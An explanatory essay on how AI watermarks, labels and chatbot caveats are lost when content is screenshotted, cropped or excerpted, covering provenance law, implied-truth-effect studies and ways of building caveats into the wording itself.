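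An AI-made picture can carry a SynthID pattern in its pixels, but a screenshot of a written answer doesn't, because the phone creates an ordinary image of the words. The text watermark does survive in the wording, and someone could type out the words and test them if there are enough. Most readers couldn't run the test, because OpenAI accepts applications for its text detector only from research, academic and similar institutions. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude's text detector is in a private preview for selected businesses and groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers.

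Even a successful test would recover very little of what the excerpt lost. It could show that Claude or ChatGPT probably helped write a sentence about a drug, but not that the next sentence in the original warned pregnant women not to take it.

### When a real photograph carries an AI mark

A durable mark can also make people doubt genuine content. On 28 November 2026 Ro Khanna, a congressman from California, posted a photograph of himself watching a football game on television with his father. People questioned the picture, and OpenAI's verification tool found a SynthID watermark in it. Khanna explained the next day that he had used AI to blur some family photos in the room for privacy, then posted a version with those photos blocked out instead of blurred. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tool found no watermark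 in that version and that a separate detector rated it unlikely to be AI-generated.

The detector seems to have worked correctly, because an OpenAI tool had processed the picture. An image generator may redraw a whole picture to change a small part of it, which could explain why such a minor edit left a watermark. The mistake was to treat a sign that AI had processed the photo as evidence that AI had invented the scene. OpenAI's help page warns that a watermark doesn't show how much of the content its tools generated or edited, but somebody who sees only a screenshot of the positive result won't see that caveat.

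Text has the same problem. If someone writes an article in Polish and asks Claude to translate it into English, the translation carries Claude's watermark, even though a person did the reporting and writing. Proofreading is less likely to create a false impression, since Claude changes few words and the watermark may be too weak to detect.

Richer metadata could help by recording that a tool had blurred three small areas and changed nothing else. But a screenshot removes the metadata and may keep the watermark. After a few reposts, a detector that checks only for the watermark could give the same result for a real photograph with a harmless edit and a complete fabrication. Watermarks last longer than metadata but carry less information, so making them harder to remove won't by itself prevent false accusations.

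### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply AI systems to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to systems already on the market since 2 December (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). The marks must be "robust", but only as far as is technically feasible, taking into account cost and the state of the art.

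The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, sets out the details. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission accepts the code as a way to demonstrate compliance with the law. Signatories to the section for providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Commission's list of signatories (2026).

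For pictures, audio and video, the code normally requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Chat text needs only the watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, needs neither. The marking system as a whole should withstand screenshots, cropping, compression, paraphrasing, and printing and scanning. These are the right tests for excerpts, but the code sets no minimum detection rate for them. Companies can use their own benchmarks until common ones exist.

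Article 50 also requires deployers, the people or organisations that use an AI system, to visibly disclose deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The act doesn't count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. Someone who reposts another person's deepfake hasn't used the AI system either, so many people who crop and forward content have no duty under this rule.

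Under the code, signatories should show a visible label at the start of a deepfake video and, where possible, at regular intervals, so that it also appears in clips and screenshots. Audio should begin with a spoken disclaimer and, where appropriate, repeat a reminder. For still images, the label can go in the top right corner, for example, but that is one of the easiest places to crop. A label across an important part of the picture would be harder to crop out, but it would also spoil more legitimate pictures.

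The code's biggest gap concerns platforms. Under the code, AI companies should not strip metadata from files that people feed into their systems, but signatories that run platforms or search engines are only encouraged to preserve it. If a social network discards the metadata on upload, as all eight did in the Washington Post's test, a file that started with the code's two marks may circulate with only one.

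California's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026 to providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. Compliance Week reports that they must offer a detection tool and attach machine-readable disclosures and, in many cases, visible ones. The act covers images, video and audio, but not text, so it doesn't cover a quoted chatbot answer. Further duties for large platforms, hosting services and makers of recording devices follow in 2027 and 2028, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Platforms will have to show users the provenance information that comes with a file. State authorities can seek civil penalties, but individuals can't sue under the act, even if an unlabelled picture misled them.

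China and India already place duties on platforms. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on several kinds of AI content that could mislead people and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and tell viewers when they find one. The measures forbid maliciously removing or forging labels, but a company can give a user a copy without the visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it.

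India's rules for online services, amended in February 2026, require prominent labels on realistic AI-made images, video and audio, and permanent metadata or a similar mark where technically feasible. Services may not let users remove these marks, and large social networks must ask uploaders whether their content is AI-made and take steps to check the answer. This duty to ask and check matters most for screenshots, which lack the original file's metadata and leave the platform to rely on a surviving watermark, detection software or the uploader's honesty.

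## Does a missing caveat make an excerpt more believable?

Readers of an excerpt that has lost its caveat may be worse off than if caveats didn't exist, because of the implied truth effect, in which warnings on some false items make those without warnings more believable. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) named the effect and measured it with fact-checkers' warnings on news headlines. Later experiments have tested for it with AI labels on pictures, with mixed results.

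### Why a missing warning can look like approval

Imagine a feed of 100 headlines, half of them true. Fact-checkers have checked 40% of the true headlines and 40% of the false ones, made no mistakes, and put a warning on every false headline they found. The 80 headlines without a warning include 50 true ones and 30 false ones, so each has a 62.5% chance of being true (50 ÷ 80), up from 50%. Readers who trust these headlines a little more are reasoning correctly, even though nobody has checked 60 of the 80.

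The general rule is easiest to write in odds, meaning the chance that a headline is true divided by the chance that it is false. If k is the share of false headlines that carry a warning, then for a headline without one:

new odds = old odds ÷ (1 − k)

This applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Pennycook and colleagues worked through a fuller version in which fact-checkers sometimes make mistakes. The result went in the same direction whatever the reader believed about the error rate or the share of headlines checked.

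The same reasoning suggests a remedy. If the fact-checkers also mark the true headlines they check as verified, 20 of the 50 true ones get a mark, leaving 30 true and 30 false headlines unmarked. An unmarked headline then again has a 50% chance of being true, because the lack of a mark means only that nobody has checked it.

### The headline experiments

In the first study, Pennycook and colleagues recruited 5,271 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, in July and August 2017. Participants rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For a randomly chosen group, half of the false headlines carried Facebook's notice "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines scored 0.220 on average in the group that saw no notices. In the other group, they scored 0.187 with a notice and 0.229 without one. True headlines also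 scored slightly higher in the group that saw notices, at 0.542 compared with 0.530. These differences are tiny, perhaps because many people overlooked the notice or didn't understand it.

The second study, in February 2019, used a warning that was much harder to miss. The 1,568 participants all had social media accounts and were willing to share political content. Each saw 32 headlines, half of them false, and said whether they would consider sharing each one on Facebook. In one group, 12 of the 16 false headlines had "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. Participants who saw no stamps said they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. Those in the group with stamps said they would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped headlines and 36.2% of the false ones without a stamp.

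The stamp worked best on false headlines that suited the reader's politics, where it cut sharing from 33.7% to 16.7%. People were also most inclined to share those headlines, so losing a caveat probably does the most harm when the content is most likely to be copied.

A third group saw "FALSE" stamped on 12 of the false headlines and "TRUE" on 12 of the true ones. As the model predicted, the implied truth effect disappeared. Sharing of unstamped false headlines fell to 26.9%, slightly below the level with no stamps. But sharing of unstamped true headlines also fell, from about 41% to 35%.

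Participants' answers about the unstamped headlines support this explanation. When only false headlines had stamps, 38.3% thought the unstamped ones had been checked and found true, compared with 16.0% when true headlines had stamps as well.

They thought this even though they had been told that an unstamped headline might be either true or unchecked. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as evidence that the effect survives an explanation of the labelling policy. The effect did survive, but the explanation gave people a good reason for the inference. They learned from it that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines, and at that rate a missing stamp should quadruple the odds that a headline is true. A harder test would be to tell people that fact-checkers had looked at only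 one headline in 20.

### When caveats do more harm than good

These results make it possible to estimate how many caveats have to survive before adding them is worthwhile. Let d be the fall in sharing when a false item still has its caveat, i the rise when the caveat is missing, and s the survival rate, counted in views. A share s of viewers get the benefit and the other 1 − s suffer the harm, so compared with a world without caveats:

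net benefit = s × d − (1 − s) × i

Setting the net benefit to zero gives the survival rate at which the harm cancels the benefit:

s = i ÷ (d + i)

In the second headline study, d was 13.7 percentage points (29.8 − 16.1) and i was 6.4 (36.2 − 29.8). The break-even survival rate is therefore 6.4 ÷ (13.7 + 6.4), or about 32%. Pennycook and colleagues similarly warn that labels would increase the spread of false news if fewer than a third of false headlines had one.

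Separate caveats in press releases reached about 20% of news stories. At that rate, the formula gives a benefit of 2.7 points and a harm of 5.1, so people would share false items 2.4 points more than if nobody had used caveats. If 50% of caveats survived, people would share false items about 3.7 points less.

This calculation's weak point is that it keeps i fixed while s changes. The 6.4 points come from an experiment in which three-quarters of the false headlines had stamps. If only a fifth of false items still had their caveats, a missing caveat would be much weaker evidence of truth, and readers who knew this should react less. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be smaller when people believe that most headlines go unchecked. The value of d is also uncertain, because the 21 experiments that Martel and Rand pooled put warnings on a similarly high proportion of the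 false posts. Readers might take rare warnings more seriously, or be less likely to look for them.

A reader who knows how often warnings survive, and believes the ones they see, can't be worse off on average. Suppose again that half of all items are true, and that 20 of every 100 false ones still have a warning. The reader doesn't believe those 20 at all. By the odds formula, they give the other 80 a 55.6% chance of being true, so their average belief across all 100 false items falls from 50% to 44.4%. But a reader who wrongly assumes that 75% of false items keep their warnings will give the other 80 an 80% chance, and their average belief rises to 64%.

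So caveats do net harm only when readers overestimate how many are kept in excerpts. This is an easy mistake to make because readers rarely find out that an excerpt has left anything out, so they have little chance to correct their estimate.

### Do AI labels make unlabelled pictures look real?

If platforms label AI pictures, people may take an unlabelled picture for a genuine photograph and think the event in it more likely to have happened. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested this on 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each saw 12 posts made to look like Instagram's, six with real news photographs and six with pictures that were generated or altered, almost all with AI. For two of the three groups, three of those six had a label reading "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated how likely it was that each event had taken place.

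Both labels lowered belief by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, while belief in unlabeled pictures rose by 0.019 when other pictures had a label. The table applies the break-even formula to these results and to the headline studies.

| Study and outcome | Fall when labelled (d) | Rise when unlabelled (i) | Break-even survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, belief in false headlines | 0.033 | 0.009 | 21% |
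| Pennycook and colleagues, sharing of false headlines | 13.7 points | 6.4 points | 32% |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, belief in all unlabelled pictures | 0.092 | 0.019 | 17% |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, belief in unlabelled AI pictures only | 0.092 | 0.011 | 11% |

The estimates for pictures are rough. The margin of error on the 0.019 alone allows a break-even rate from 6% to 25%. More importantly, the 0.011 for AI pictures was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Only the increase for real photographs, 0.024, was clearly above zero, and believing a real photograph more is an improvement. The study was too small to establish whether the two kinds of picture differ, and its participants were young and skilled with the internet.

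*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two much larger experiments on political news posts, with 11,044 participants in total. It also found that labelling only some of the AI pictures made unlabelled content seem more authentic. The labels lowered belief in posts whose claims were true.

The results may vary because labels can have opposing effects. Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found that seeing labelled AI pictures had almost no overall effect on whether people thought a later, unlabelled AI picture was human-made. In their analysis, the missing label made the later picture seem more authentic, but the earlier labels had made people more suspicious of pictures in general, and the two effects cancelled out. If so, the net effect could depend on details such as how many labels people have just seen.

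*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) reports a user study that separates the origin of a picture from the truth of the claim beside it. In April 2025, 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union judged 24 social media posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim with an AI-made or human-made picture. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI-made picture, and a third group saw labelling that was wrong on one in three posts.

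Labels made people slightly more likely to reject false claims illustrated with AI pictures (84.9% of the time, compared with 82.1% without labels). But people who saw labels were also more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures, such as an old photograph with a false caption, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI pictures. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels, although this difference was barely significant.

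People seem to have used the label as a shortcut, treating "AI-generated" as a sign that a claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true. That is a mistake even when the labels are perfect, because human-made pictures can illustrate false claims. An implied truth effect could explain this pattern, but so could distraction, if thinking about AI made people less alert to older kinds of deception. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

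The group with incorrect labels is the closest match to someone looking at a cropped AI picture, because it saw some AI pictures with labels and some without. Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to fall for unlabelled AI pictures when labels are in use, but their main comparison doesn't quite show that. This group did worse on false claims with AI pictures than people who saw every AI picture labelled, but this could simply be because a third of those pictures had no label to warn them. Showing an implied truth effect would require evidence that the unlabelled AI pictures were more convincing to this group than the same pictures were to the group that saw no labels.

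The effect may not occur with text. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover when they tested AI labels on headlines. Results from Gallegos and colleagues suggest one reason. The policy messages they tested were about equally persuasive whether they were attributed to AI, to a human expert or to no one. If readers don't care who wrote an argument, wrongly assuming a human author shouldn't make it more convincing, so d and i are both close to zero.

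### Which excerpts should benefit from the effect?

In these experiments, the unlabelled items never had a label, whereas an excerpt may have had a caveat that somebody cut off. A reader who sees only the final item can't tell the difference, so the effect depends on whether they expected a caveat. The odds formula shows how strong that expectation would need to be. For excerpts, k is the share of unreliable items that originally had a caveat, multiplied by the survival rate.

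The expectation is most plausible for AI pictures and videos. As more laws require labels, people may come to assume that an unlabelled picture is real. In the 2025 audit of five platforms, only about a third of AI posts had a label. Someone who knew that and initially thought a picture was equally likely to be real or AI-made should put the chance that it is real at 60% after seeing no label. If they instead thought the law had raised labelling to 90%, they would put that chance at 91%. A campaign telling the public to look for AI labels could therefore backfire if it didn't also tell them how many AI posts have no label.

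A well-known visible watermark can create the same expectation. People who have seen many Sora videos with a moving logo may look for the logo and be less suspicious of a clip without it. This gives a deceiver a stronger reason to remove the logo, because the clip could then be more convincing than if Sora had never used one.

But many people are too suspicious to reason this way. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real agency photograph or a matching AI picture, and many believed that even the real photograph was synthetic. In the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 67.3% of the people who saw only correct labels said they had noticed unlabeled AI pictures. The question may have prompted some of them to agree, but these people weren't treating a missing label as proof that a picture was real. Their suspicion limits the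 implied truth effect, but it also makes them doubt real photographs.

The setting probably matters too. In the headline and Instagram experiments, people saw labelled and unlabelled items one after another, as they might in a social media feed. A screenshot in a family group chat usually arrives without labelled items beside it to remind people that labels exist.

Marking genuine content could solve the problem in principle, as the "TRUE" stamps did for headlines. YouTube already shows "Captured with a camera" on some videos whose metadata supports it, and Mitrevska and colleagues suggest labelling human-made pictures as well as AI ones. They recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people looking at real and AI-made faces, and found no clear sign that people could tell when a label was wrong. This is weak evidence that viewers depend on labels, partly because the researchers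 had chosen AI faces that an earlier group found easy to recognise as artificial.

Screenshots and crops would remove the "human-made" labels too. Once people were used to seeing both kinds of label, they would infer nothing about the origin of a picture that had neither, and for most excerpts they would be right. But genuine photographs would also lose some credibility when shared as screenshots, just as the unstamped true headlines did.

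A missing disclaimer probably matters little in chatbot text, because readers have little reason to expect one. Only 11% of the mental-health answers in the largest recent test had a disclaimer. Suppose half of all answers were unreliable and every disclaimer was on one of those. Then 22% of the unreliable answers had a disclaimer, and if 20% of those disclaimers survived excerpting, k would be 4.4%. A reader who thought an answer was 50% likely to be reliable should move to 51.1% on seeing no disclaimer. The real shift should be even smaller, because chatbots also put disclaimers on correct answers. Cropping out a disclaimer still removes whatever protection it offered, but it is unlikely to make the answer more convincing than if chatbots had never used disclaimers.

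Of the same answers, 85% advised seeing a professional, which is common enough for people to expect that advice. Chatbots give it with good and bad answers alike, so its absence is weak evidence of whether an answer is right. Its absence could still mislead someone about what to do. A person whose own medical questions always get "see your doctor" might read a friend's screenshot without that line and conclude that this problem doesn't need a doctor. None of the experiments tested this.

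Hedges are the most worrying case. Cutting a hedge changes the claim itself, from "the drug may help" to "the drug helps", so it can mislead readers even if they infer nothing from the omission. The implied truth effect can make this worse if readers know that the chatbot usually hedges when it is unsure, because they may take the plain statement as a sign of confidence. The better a model's hedges match its accuracy, the more reason readers have to trust its plain statements, including those that lost their hedges in excerpting.

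## Can the caveat be built into the content so that it is hard to cut out?

Writers can often put a caveat inside the sentence that people want to copy, so that nobody can quote the claim accurately without it. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff guidance *.com Disclosures* (2013) advises advertisers to put any limits on a claim into the claim itself when practical, instead of adding a separate disclosure. In its simplest example, someone selling fake pearls online should write "imitation" directly before "pearl", where the word works best. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026), a law firm's handbook, still asks online marketers whether the claim itself could include the required information.

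Under the guidance, advertisers also shouldn't assume that people will see several short ads together, so each tweet needs its own disclosure if it would need one when "viewed in isolation". A chatbot's answer can be tested in a similar way, by reading each sentence alone and asking whether it could mislead or endanger someone who saw nothing else.

### Ways to build a caveat in

The most direct technique is to put the limit in the same clause as the claim, but its position matters. "This ladder holds 150 kg on flat ground" loses its limit if a preview cuts off the end. "On flat ground, this ladder holds 150 kg" avoids that problem, but someone can start quoting after the comma. "A ladder on flat ground holds 150 kg" is safer because the limit is part of the subject, so cutting off either end breaks the sentence. In all three versions, the limit survives a screenshot or crop that keeps the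 whole sentence, but a paraphrase or AI summary could drop it.

A sentence can also include a range, a date and a source. "The repair will cost £5 million" is much less informative than "Engineers estimated in March 2026 that the repair would cost £4 million to £6 million." This helps most with screenshots and quotations that circulate for months, because readers can see how old the figure is and where to check it. A summary may still reduce the range to a single number.

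Instructions are safer when written as things to do than as things to avoid. The hospital's seizure advice became dangerous when Google's snippet left out the "do not". "Let the person move freely" and "Keep the person's mouth empty" would have been safe without any heading, and they contain no "not" that a careless rewrite could drop. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* lists affirmative wording among the important features of medication warnings. However, readers may not learn what the danger is unless the instruction includes the reason, as in "Mix bleach only with water, because bleach and ammonia make a toxic gas."

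A warning about one step can go inside that step. Technical manuals come close to this. SEW-Eurodrive's *Structure of embedded warnings* describes a warning placed just before the dangerous step that gives a signal word, the danger, the possible consequences and how to prevent them. The American standards body ANSI distinguishes such embedded messages from safety messages that are grouped together or apply to a whole section. A screenshot of the step should include an embedded warning, but someone could still copy only the instruction. The precaution is harder to leave out when it is part of the instruction, as in "Open a window, then pour in the cleaner."

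Fiction can include invented names and places and impossible details throughout, so that any sentence from it looks like fiction. This protects against crops, screenshots and quotations. It works less well against summaries, which may keep the plot and drop the details that made the story absurd.

### Four worked examples

The table applies these techniques to four requests. The drug, the tea, the town and the study are all invented.

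| Request | Answer with an attached caveat | Likely excerpt | Answer with built-in caveats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A medicine dose | Adults can take two 200 mg Dorvexin tablets every four to six hours. Do not take more than eight tablets in 24 hours. Do not take Dorvexin if you have kidney disease. This is not medical advice. | Adults can take two 200 mg Dorvexin tablets every four to six hours. | Adults with healthy kidneys can take two 200 mg Dorvexin tablets up to four times in 24 hours, at least four hours apart. People with kidney disease should ask a pharmacist which painkiller to use instead of Dorvexin. |
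| A mock news article | This article is satire. The Treasury will fine households £50 each time they boil a kettle twice. The fines begin in April. | The Treasury will fine households £50 each time they boil a kettle twice. | The Ministry of Kettles will fine households in Lower Teabury 50 biscuits each time they boil the same water twice. Kettle inspectors will start collecting the biscuits in April. |
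| A one-sided persuasive essay | As you asked, this essay argues only one side. Closing Merrowby High Street to cars will bring shoppers back. No business will suffer. The council should close it this summer. | Closing Merrowby High Street to cars will bring shoppers back. No business will suffer. | Supporters of a car-free High Street in Merrowby expect it to attract more shoppers than it drives away. Supporters would accept some lost trade in return for cleaner air. Supporters want the council to close the street to cars this summer. |
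| A summary of a weak study | Silverwort tea improves memory, a new study has found. The study was a survey of 60 people and can't show cause and effect. | Silverwort tea improves memory, a new study has found. | The silverwort tea drinkers in a 2026 survey of 60 adults were ten years younger than the others, on average, and remembered more words. As of December 2026, nobody has tested in an experiment whether the tea affects memory. |

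The excerpt about the medicine is dangerous even for healthy adults. Someone who took two tablets every four hours would take 12 in a day, and the limit is eight. The built-in version puts the daily limit, the gap between doses and the kidney condition into one sentence. If somebody cuts that sentence off at the comma, the reader still sees the daily limit. The second sentence of that version is safe to quote alone because it tells people with kidney disease what to do and gives no dose.

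One sentence can't hold every limit. A real medicine might also be unsafe during pregnancy or with certain other drugs, and some people don't know they have kidney disease. The writer has to choose the limits that would be most harmful to miss and put the rest in separate sentences. A caveat that survives can still fail if people misread it. A review for the National Academies found that patients often misunderstand prescription instructions and warnings.

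Both sentences of the built-in satire contain something absurd, so neither should mislead anyone. The joke has to continue throughout, because a sentence with nothing funny in it, like the attached version's last one, "The fines begin in April", could be from any newspaper. An invented place name wouldn't be enough on its own, because a reader in another country may not know that Lower Teabury doesn't exist. The changes make the article less funny, since deadpan satire is funny partly because it looks real. An AI summary could also reduce the article to "government to fine people for reboiling kettles", which is close to the original problem.

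The essay is the hardest of the four to build a caveat into. Each sentence of the built-in version makes clear whose view it gives, so a screenshot won't look like the chatbot's own recommendation. But that version is dull, and no student could use it in a debate. Replacing "Supporters" with "They" would make the prose smoother, but then the last two sentences wouldn't show whose view they gave. "I would accept some lost trade in return for cleaner air" works well in a student's speech, but in a screenshot of a chatbot, "I" would seem to mean the chatbot.

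A reasonable compromise is to let the opinions be one-sided but limit the factual claims. "The council should close the street" is plainly an opinion, whereas "No business will suffer" is a prediction that few people could defend. Even if every sentence in an essay is true, the essay can still mislead by leaving out the other side. The attached note doesn't solve this, because it doesn't tell readers what the other side would say.

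The tea summary in the table gives the ages first. If it had read "Tea drinkers remembered more words, but they were also ten years younger", anyone who stopped at the comma would have lost the caveat. Naming another possible cause is probably better than writing that the study "can't show cause and effect". *Causal theory error in college students' understanding of science studies* describes people's tendency to infer causation when events occur together, and argues that it isn't enough to leave readers to correct this themselves.

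*What's not in the news headlines or titles of Alzheimer disease articles?* (Triunfol and Gouveia, 2021) discusses headlines that omit a two-word caveat, "in mice", even though Alzheimer's disease doesn't occur naturally in mice. The omission is common enough that a Twitter account devoted to pointing it out had 70,400 followers in January 2021.

### Warnings inside instructions

No published trial seems to have compared built-in and attached caveats in excerpted AI outputs. The closest evidence about behaviour comes from older research on product labels.

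In *Product warning labels*, Pobojewski describes experiments by J. Paul Frantz, an engineer at the University of Michigan, in the early 1990s. Frantz told 80 students that he was studying how background music affects household tasks, and filmed them with a hidden camera as they unclogged a sink with drain cleaner and put sealant on a wooden plant stand. The students were more likely to read the safety information when it was in the directions for use (82%) than when it was in a separate warning section (48%).

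More explicit wording also helped. More than twice as many people followed a precaution when the label said, for example, "open a window" instead of "use in a well-ventilated area". When explicit precautions were in the directions, the compliance rate was six times as high as with the label the product was sold with. Pobojewski doesn't give the underlying rates, so this could mean a rise from 5% to 30% or from 15% to 90%.

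These labels were complete, but Frantz found that many students scanned them for the part that would help them finish the task and filtered out the rest. A student who read only the directions was in much the same position as someone who sees a screenshot of a chatbot's instructions without the warning below them.

Later research is mixed. Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002) conclude in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* that warnings work best close to the hazard in time and space. In one experiment they cite, 98% of participants noticed a warning on the file cabinet they were using. But they call the findings on product instructions "equivocal", because some studies favour putting warnings inside the instructions and others favour putting warnings before them.

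A master's thesis, *The influence of position, highlighting, and imbedding on warning effectiveness*, suggests a reason to put critical safety information both in a product's directions and in a separate warning section. When the information was only in the directions, more people read it and could recall it, but then forgot to act on it. A separate warning section greatly reduced this forgetting. But if that section opened with an unnecessary statement, people often stopped reading before the important one, and fewer complied. Only 37% complied even with the best label.

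The best place for a warning may also depend on the reader's experience. *The effects of knowledge type and warning format on attention to elements*, Benysh's dissertation with 16 participants, found that warnings inside the instructions helped people who knew little about the device, while conspicuous warnings helped those who knew more. The sample is very small, but the result makes sense, because beginners follow each step, while experienced users skim and may need a warning that stands out. People who ask a chatbot how to do something are often beginners, so warnings inside the steps should suit them, but a screenshot of the answer can reach both groups.

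Making a separate warning more conspicuous isn't a reliable substitute for building the caveat into the content. *The Impact of Hazard Statement Design Elements in Procedures* (2023) reports a laboratory study and a realistic simulation of industrial work. Boxes and highlighting didn't make people more likely to follow the safety statements in written procedures, and in both studies people were less likely to follow statements with an alert icon. According to Vital Record's *Use of alert icons shown to worsen worker adherence to hazard statements*, the researchers concluded that research on consumer products doesn't necessarily apply to workplace procedures. By the same reasoning, Frantz's results with drain cleaner may not apply to chatbot answers.

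### Explaining a hedge in the same sentence

The closest evidence about wording comes from research on intelligence reports. American intelligence agencies use words such as "likely" and "very unlikely", whose official meanings are listed in a separate table. "Likely", for example, means a chance of 55% to 80%. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people understood these words better when the numbers were in the sentence itself.

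The researchers showed 924 people eight statements from real reports. One group saw the range in brackets after the word, as in "likely (55–80%)". A second group could click a link to the table, a third could see the range by moving the cursor over the word, and the last group saw no numbers. For each statement, participants gave the lowest and highest chance they thought the authors meant. The researchers then measured how much that range overlapped with the official one.

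Their scoring was harsh. Someone who took "likely" to mean 60% to 75% got only 60% for overlap, although the whole answer was within the official range. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, rescored the data to give such answers full marks. This raised the scores but didn't change the pattern.

| Where the numbers were | Average overlap, original scoring | Average overlap, new scoring |
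|---|---|---|
| In the sentence | 66% | 82% |
| Under the cursor | 40% | 60% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 60% |
| Nowhere | 32% | 51% |

The main reason seems to be that people rarely looked for the numbers. Only 47% of the group with a link opened the table, and those who did opened it for an average of two of the eight statements. The group as a whole therefore checked about 12% of the statements (0.47 × 2 ÷ 8). That matches an earlier study of climate reports by Budescu and colleagues, in which people clicked on the link about one time in eight.

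The experiment didn't involve excerpting, but it allows a rough estimate of the effect. Someone who reads a sentence copied without the link to its table is in the same position as the group that saw no numbers. If the range is in the sentence, it gets copied too. Under the new scoring, the built-in version therefore has an advantage of 22 points before excerpting (82 − 60) and 31 points afterwards (82 − 51). Most of the benefit comes from readers who had the full text but didn't look up the numbers. These figures measure whether people understood the word, not whether they believed the claim or acted on it.

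The choice of words matters even when a number accompanies them. People varied more in how they interpreted "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than "likely" and "very likely". The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research by Jenkins and colleagues in which the order of the words and the number also mattered. When people read "unlikely (20% chance)", they tended to pick outcomes at or beyond the end of the possible range. When they read "20% chance (unlikely)", their answers were spread fairly evenly above and below the correct one. A chatbot that has a reliable number should probably give it first.

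### The costs of building caveats in

Built-in caveats make sentences longer, but not necessarily the whole answer. In the medicine example, the sentence with the dose grew from 13 words to 23, while the whole answer grew only from 37 to 38 because it no longer needed separate warnings. The longer sentence is still harder to read. The prose can also become clumsy if every sentence has to make sense alone, since the writer has to repeat names instead of using "it" or "they".

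A bigger risk is that readers learn to ignore caveats. The FTC recommends repeating a disclosure where necessary, but not so often that people ignore it. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Why Warnings Fail* (2004), people may ignore warnings because they learn from experience that warnings are frequent and accidents are few. *Designing for Knowledge Generalization in Medical Device Instructions Among Health Care Professionals* found that obvious information can also encourage experienced staff to skip parts of the instructions and miss safety information.

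Heavy hedging can also make a text less believable than it should be, as seems to have happened with the hedged sweetener text in Ghafouri and Ferrara's study. Marking every uncertain claim also gives readers more work. *U-Lens* (2026), a paper on long chatbot answers, points out that users still have to decide which uncertain parts deserve attention and what to do about them in the time they have. One precise limit on the sentence that matters is therefore better than "may" in every sentence.

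Moderate caution doesn't seem to put off professional readers. Neither Adams and colleagues nor Sumner and colleagues found evidence that caveats in press releases reduce news coverage.

A built-in hedge also has to be accurate, and chatbots aren't always good at judging their own uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research by Ulmer and colleagues in which models tended to prioritize helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. It also describes a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of their quality. Eikema and colleagues have since made models' hedges more accurate with extra training. Limits such as "adults with healthy kidneys" or "in mice" avoid much of this problem because the model can take them from its source instead of estimating its own reliability.

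Some users have good reasons to want text without caveats. A novelist doesn't want a character's medical advice to come with a list of exceptions, and a shop may have room for only six words on a sign. Others want to mislead people, and they can delete "with healthy kidneys" or ask another chatbot to do it. Still, removing a built-in caveat changes the words of the claim. Someone can crop out a separate disclaimer and still quote the rest exactly, but if they delete three words from the middle of a sentence, they have to either show the gap or misquote it. That should stop many journalists and other careful people from cutting the caveat.

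### What apps and websites can do

Product design can help keep attached caveats with the content. ChatGPT and several other chatbots let users share a link to a saved copy of a conversation that shows the question and the whole answer. This restores the context that a screenshot leaves out, but only for people who open the link. Many won't, since Facebook users often forward links without opening them and people in the intelligence experiment rarely opened the table. The link's preview should therefore include the most important caveat.

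People may also avoid these links because the rest of the conversation is private. An app could let them share one question and its answer, or make a picture from a passage they select. The picture could include the question, the date and any warning that applies to the passage. A warning between the question and the answer would be harder to crop out than one along the bottom. People would use this only if it were about as easy as taking a screenshot.

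A "copy" button could include the relevant warning when someone selects a dose. Users who need clean text should be able to turn this off, but if it were the default, many careless copies would still include the warning. For short posts, the FTC suggests putting a disclosure at the beginning, or leaving enough free space that it won't disappear when someone republishes the post with a comment.

Website owners have some control over what search engines quote. According to Google's *Featured snippets and your website*, "nosnippet" blocks all snippets from a page, "data-nosnippet" keeps a chosen passage out of them, and "max-snippet" limits their length. A low limit can make Google less likely to feature a page, but doesn't guarantee that it won't. Owners can't choose a page or passage for Google to feature.

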